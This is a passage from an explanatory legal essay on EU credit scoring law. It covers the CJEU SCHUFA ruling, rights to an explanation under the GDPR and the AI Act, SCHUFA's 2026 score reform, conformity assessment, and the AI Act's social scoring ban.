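An agency would give an inadequate answer if it said, "Your score is 50. We calculated it by a recognised statistical method from your payment history and other relevant data." It could send the same explanation to everyone, and the applicant would have nothing to dispute. If the score had hundreds of inputs, sending only the formula would also be inadequate, because few applicants could work out what it meant for them.

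An adequate answer would list the three entries in the table, with the points each one earned and the points available. The applicant could then see that they lost 30 points for the missed payment and 20 for the four applications.

The agency could also explain how different data would have changed the score. It would have been 60 with three applications instead of four, or 80 with no missed payment. Either change would have met the phone company's minimum of 60, but the applicant needs to learn that minimum too, most likely from the phone company.

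### Explanations that flatter the scorer

Statements of this last kind are called counterfactual explanations. Langenbucher and Bauer see a risk in relying on them, because only the agency has the model and can generate the explanations, and it can choose those that make its decisions look reasonable. They do think complex models can be explained, since mathematical methods can condense even a neural network into a form that consumers, or at least experts, can follow.

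In the example, the agency could tell the applicant only that one fewer application would have led to a contract. This is true, but it leaves out the missed payment, which mattered more. If the record of that missed payment was wrong, the applicant might never learn that it had lowered their score by 30 points. An outsider who cannot see the model has no easy way to detect the omission.

Langenbucher and Bauer therefore want a neutral body, probably a public one, to inspect models and produce standardised explanations. They also regret that consumers cannot demand the formula, which experts could use to audit the score and help with lawsuits.

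The judgment gives more protection than they suggest. They quote the Court as holding that a counterfactual "will be transparent enough". In paragraph 62, the Court wrote only that the referring court "could" find it so, and the duty to explain the principles actually applied remains. An agency that left out the most important factor would have trouble showing that it had met that duty. The Court also held that a complex formula is not enough by itself, but it did not forbid an authority or court to order disclosure of the formula as well.

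Article 58 of the GDPR already lets authorities obtain all the information they need from a controller, so they could compare an explanation with the model behind it. But they would usually do this after a complaint, and the applicant in the example has no obvious reason to complain. Langenbucher and Bauer's proposal would help people who do not know anything is wrong.

Some models may still be hard to explain. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, a speech on the CJEU's rulings, cites a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data. The Court held that the EU directive on such data ruled out self-learning systems, partly because it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. The Court has not banned such systems from credit scoring. But complexity does not excuse a failure to explain, so an agency that cannot explain its model should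 not use it for Article 22 decisions.

### SCHUFA's new score

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score based on 12 criteria instead of about 250 data attributes, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Scores run from 0 to 999, and SCHUFA publishes the criteria so that people can recalculate their own. Someone with no payment problems on record gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has resolved a problem gets 100 at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score for anyone with an unresolved payment problem.

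SCHUFA describes the change as voluntary, though Huertas notes that commentators thought the CJEU's rulings had made it practically unavoidable. People can see their data and score in a free online account. Until now, SCHUFA showed consumers a different score from the industry scores it sold to companies. The new score is the same for both, which removes the kind of mismatch CK faced.

The reform also weakens the argument for secrecy. SCHUFA says the new score still predicts well and that its customers' tests confirm this. If so, it did not need a secret method to produce a useful score. However, Huertas lists the consumer's age among the 12 criteria, which may cause trouble because the new section 37a BDSG reportedly bars age from scores.

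Many applicants will not benefit from the new score yet, because by March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. If a bank rejects someone on the basis of an old score, explaining the new one does not meet the CJEU's standard, because the explanation must cover the calculation actually applied.

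### The right against the lender

Article 86 of the AI Act and the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, give people a right to an explanation from the company that uses a score. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026. FPF's case-law chapter noted that the directive's 2021 draft already gave consumers the right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment, to human intervention and to contest the result. Article 18(8) of the final directive contains these protections, which Langenbucher, in *AI Credit Underwriting and Scoring*, summarises as "explainability and human oversight".

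Article 18(8) applies when a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision. It therefore covers some applicants whom Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Because Article 18(8) is part of a directive, applicants have to rely on the national law that implements it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) treats the Dun & Bradstreet judgment as relevant to these lending rules too, since lenders often use agencies to assess applicants.

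The directive puts the duty on the lender, which creates the same information gap as in the SCHUFA case. Huertas advises financial firms to require agencies by contract to supply enough information for an explanation. The directive would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract with monthly fees is not consumer credit. For contracts like hers, the GDPR remains the main source of a right to an explanation.

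## How the ruling fits with the AI Act

The GDPR governs what organisations do with personal data, while the AI Act governs AI systems. When an AI system produces a credit score, both laws can apply. *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the AI Act as product safety law with some concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights.

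A company can also be subject to only one of the two laws. In its 2022 post on the draft Act, the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the duties for high-risk systems apply even if a human makes the final decision, so they cover many cases outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If a company automates decisions without AI, only the GDPR applies.

### Whether a credit score comes from an AI system

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The important word for credit scores is "infers". In *Conformity Assessments Under the proposed EU AI Act*, Demetzou and Rovilos (2023) compared the definition the Council wanted, which depended on how a system produces its output, with the Parliament's, which depended on what the output is. "Infers"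 came from the Council's version.

The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Software that adds up points from a table written by a credit manager is therefore not an AI system, but a neural network trained on past loans clearly is.

Many conventional scores fall in between. A statistician might use data on past loans to set the points for each factor through logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system mention linear and logistic regression among established methods that do not go beyond basic data processing. But that passage is about systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, so a lender cannot be sure it covers a credit score.

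In *Unfit for purpose*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS, Arnal (2025) criticises this uncertainty. Arnal wants supervisors to give early guidance to avoid overregulating well-established statistical models and to keep authorities in different countries from reaching different answers.

An agency that avoids the AI Act in this way still has to comply with the GDPR. The SCHUFA judgment does not depend on the technique behind the score. If banks draw strongly on the handwritten points table, its scores can be Article 22 decisions too.

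### Why credit scoring is high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. According to the preamble, these systems affect access to money, housing, electricity and phone services, and can perpetuate discrimination.

The AI Act's high-risk classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, so a credit agency can know in advance that its scoring system is high-risk. To know whether the SCHUFA judgment applies, the agency may have to find out how its customers use the score.

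The exceptions in Article 6(3) are unlikely to help an agency, because a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, and the CJEU treated SCHUFA's scoring as profiling. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that one exception is for a system that only prepares for an assessment listed in that annex. This resembles SCHUFA's argument that its customers make the actual decisions.

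The duties for these systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

EU legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Standards matter because authorities presume that a system that follows them meets the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable that its research service has since updated.

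### The conformity assessment, step by step

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, somebody must show that it meets the Act's requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum and OneTrust, a company that sells compliance software, have published two editions of a guide to this conformity assessment. Demetzou and Vasileios Rovilos wrote the first in November 2023, when the Act was still a draft. Andreea Serban joined them for the second, which appeared in April 2025 and covers the final text. The August 2026 start it gives for high-risk duties is now out of date, but the four steps it describes are still useful.

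An agency that has trained a model on past loans, runs it on its own computers and sells the scores to banks must first establish that the model is a high-risk AI system and that the agency is responsible for the assessment. The party normally responsible is the provider, which develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank also becomes a provider, with the same duties, if it changes a model's purpose, for example by buying one designed to choose advertisements and using it to score loan applicants.

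The agency must complete the conformity assessment before it first uses the model, even if it never sells the software. It needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, meaning a change of purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance. Monthly retraining does not count if the agency planned and documented it in the first assessment.

Third, the agency must find out who carries out the assessment. Some biometric systems need an independent body, but the provider of a credit-scoring system does its own assessment. The agency checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and whether the system's design process and later monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and adds the CE mark.

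The fourth step is to check the model against the requirements. The agency must identify and reduce risks to people's rights. Its training data must be relevant, representative and checked for errors and bias. If few past loans went to recent immigrants, for example, the model may score them inaccurately. The system must log its operation automatically, and the agency must keep the logs for at least six months. The agency must also tell the banks how accurate the model is and what its limits are, make human oversight possible, and protect the model against faults and attacks.

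Serban and colleagues note that the declaration of conformity for a system that processes personal data must state that the system complies with the GDPR. After the SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency would have trouble signing that honestly if its customers draw strongly on its scores and none of the exceptions in Article 22(2) GDPR applies.

The assessment still gives applicants only limited protection. The agency has a commercial interest in finding its own model sound, and no outsider has to check the model before the agency issues its first score. The assessment also covers the system as a whole, so a model can meet every requirement and still give one person a bad score because of a false entry in their file. That person will need the GDPR's rights to see the data and have it corrected.

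### Which company has which duties

The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Drafts of the Act called deployers "users". The GDPR gives most duties to the controller. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that once a system is in use, the controller will probably be the customer rather than the provider, which may at most process data on the customer's behalf. Sebastião Barros Vale presented points from this analysis at an event with the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay*.

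FPF's description fits a bank that buys scoring software and runs it on its own applicants, but not SCHUFA, which calculates scores from data it holds and sells the results. A credit agency that does this with its own AI model is the provider, a deployer and the controller. This is an exception to FPF's claim but does not refute it, because the claim was only about what is likely. INTA's *How the EU AI Act Supplements GDPR* explains that the AI Act does not specify who the controller is, which depends on the GDPR's own definition.

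The division of duties also explains FPF's warning that a system with human oversight may still fall under Article 22. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to build in features that let a person oversee the system, but the deployer has to make sure that somebody uses them. A bank's system could therefore include an override function that its employees never use.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency is taking Article 22 decisions if the bank's staff follow its low scores almost every time, even if those staff are well trained. Both companies might still have met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

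Oversight can still help the agency if it changes results. Suppose a bank's records show that its staff approved 300 of 1,000 applicants with low scores after looking at their income and savings. This would be evidence that the bank does not draw strongly on the score, at least for applicants like these. But the Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months, and OQ, who complained in 2018, did not get the CJEU's answer until 2023. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have nothing left to show a court in such a dispute.

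### When a credit score becomes social scoring

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and one of them is social scoring. The ban in Article 5(1)(c) has applied since 2 February 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone it. In its *Red Lines* post of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum sets out three conditions from the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, all of which must be met:

- somebody markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it;
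- the system is intended to evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics;
- the score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

In its guidelines, the Commission uses the SCHUFA judgment to explain the second condition. SCHUFA placed people in groups with similar characteristics and used the groups' past behaviour to predict whether each person would repay. The Commission says this kind of scoring can be an "evaluation" under the ban as well as profiling under the GDPR. It also counts paying debts as social behaviour. An AI credit score built from several years of records therefore easily meets the first two conditions, and whether the ban applies depends on the third.

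A credit score based on relevant financial data normally falls outside the AI Act's ban on social scoring. If an agency lowers someone's score for three unpaid loans and a bank then refuses them another loan, the data and the refusal belong to the same context, and the refusal is proportionate. The system is high-risk but lawful if it meets the Act's requirements. By contrast, under the guidelines, the ban may cover a private credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to assess people for housing loans.

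The hardest data to judge are those that predict repayment but have no obvious connection with it. For example, an agency might find that people who shop online late at night repay less often. Under the guidelines, the relevance of such data depends on whether they have an apparent connection with the purpose of the score and on what people can reasonably expect. If predictive power alone made data relevant, as an agency could argue, the first part of the third condition would rarely stop a credit agency, because agencies have little reason to collect data that predict nothing. Other laws settle some of these cases. The Consumer Credit Directive, for example, forbids lenders to take data from social networks when they assess applicants.

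The ban also covers a score that one organisation produces and another uses. The score need only play a sufficiently significant role in the worse treatment, even alongside a human assessment. This is close to the "draws strongly" test, but a person's explicit consent can make an Article 22 decision lawful, while the social scoring ban has no exception for consent. FPF knew of no enforcement action under the ban when it published its analysis, so regulators have yet to show how strictly they will interpret the third condition.

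### Two rights to an explanation

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act overlaps with the one in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, but they differ in scope.

| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller that took the automated decision | The deployer that took the decision |
| Who can ask | The person whose data the controller used | Any person the decision affects |
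| Which decisions | Article 22 decisions, which must be solely automated | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including those with human involvement |
| What effect | A legal or similarly significant effect | The same, if the person also considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What the answer covers | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

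Demetzou and Rovilos reported that the Parliament's broader draft also entitled people to an explanation of "the related input data". The final Article 86 does not mention input data, so an applicant who wants to know which debt lowered their score is better off with the GDPR. Demetzou and Rovilos also saw that the right would depend on how the provider designs the system, since a deployer cannot explain an output it cannot interpret.

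When a bank buys a score from an agency, it is not clear who the deployer is, because the bank decides on the loan but the agency runs the system. If only the agency is a deployer, the bank's refusal is not a deployer's decision, and Article 86, read literally, would not cover it. A court could avoid that result by treating the score itself as the agency's decision, as the CJEU did in SCHUFA. If the bank is a deployer because it uses the output, it must explain its decision but will need the agency's help to do so. A similar gap led the CJEU to read "decision" broadly.

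Article 86(3) also limits the article to cases where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A person refused by a fully automated system should therefore use Article 15 of the GDPR, and an applicant for consumer credit can use the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 is most useful in cases that neither law covers, such as when a phone company employee considers an AI credit score along with other information and then turns a customer down.

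That customer may have to wait, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself. Article 86 will also give the customer less than Article 22 would, because it provides an explanation but no right to human intervention or to contest the result. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the AI Act could extend those two rights to people outside Article 22.

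### Whether the two laws conflict

In its 2022 analysis, FPF concluded that the GDPR and the AI Act are "bound to work in tandem", but it also wanted lawmakers to coordinate them better. Arnal, writing after the SCHUFA judgment and with the final Act in force, argues that the two laws' requirements for credit scoring overlap and sometimes conflict, leaving financial institutions unsure how to comply.

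FPF's view is most convincing on documentation. The Act requires a provider to record the system's general logic, its main design choices and the relevance of its parameters. A bank that buys a scoring system can use much of this documentation to meet its GDPR duties to inform applicants and assess risks. A data protection authority could also compare the records with the explanation an applicant received.

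The AI Act also complements the GDPR on testing for discrimination. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups equally, a company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR strictly protects. The AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The omnibus extended this legal basis to deployers, so a bank can run the same check on a system it has bought.

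Arnal's criticism is stronger on whether an agency may produce scores at all. An agency could complete its conformity assessment, attach the CE mark and still break the law with every score it produces, because banks draw strongly on its scores and no exception in Article 22(2) applies. The AI Act does not supply an exception, and its preamble says that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under data protection law. Certification would not have helped the Austrian agency KSV1870.

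An agency can obey both laws by obtaining valid consent or by not scoring the person, so the laws do not strictly conflict. But neither option is a practical basis for a credit market, and Arnal doubts that lenders can safely rely on consent or contractual necessity. Arnal proposes a legal basis written specifically for credit scoring. Germany's new section 37a is a law of this kind, but it applies only in Germany. If each member state writes its own, agencies that work across borders will face the fragmentation that Arnal wants to avoid.

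EU legislators have accepted part of the criticism. They say in the omnibus's preamble that supervision under different laws should not create overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, have also been working on joint guidelines on the two laws. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, expected the guidelines to clarify the overlap. Credit agencies would benefit most from clarification on whether a bank that buys a score is a deployer, and whether a score calculated by logistic regression comes from an AI system.
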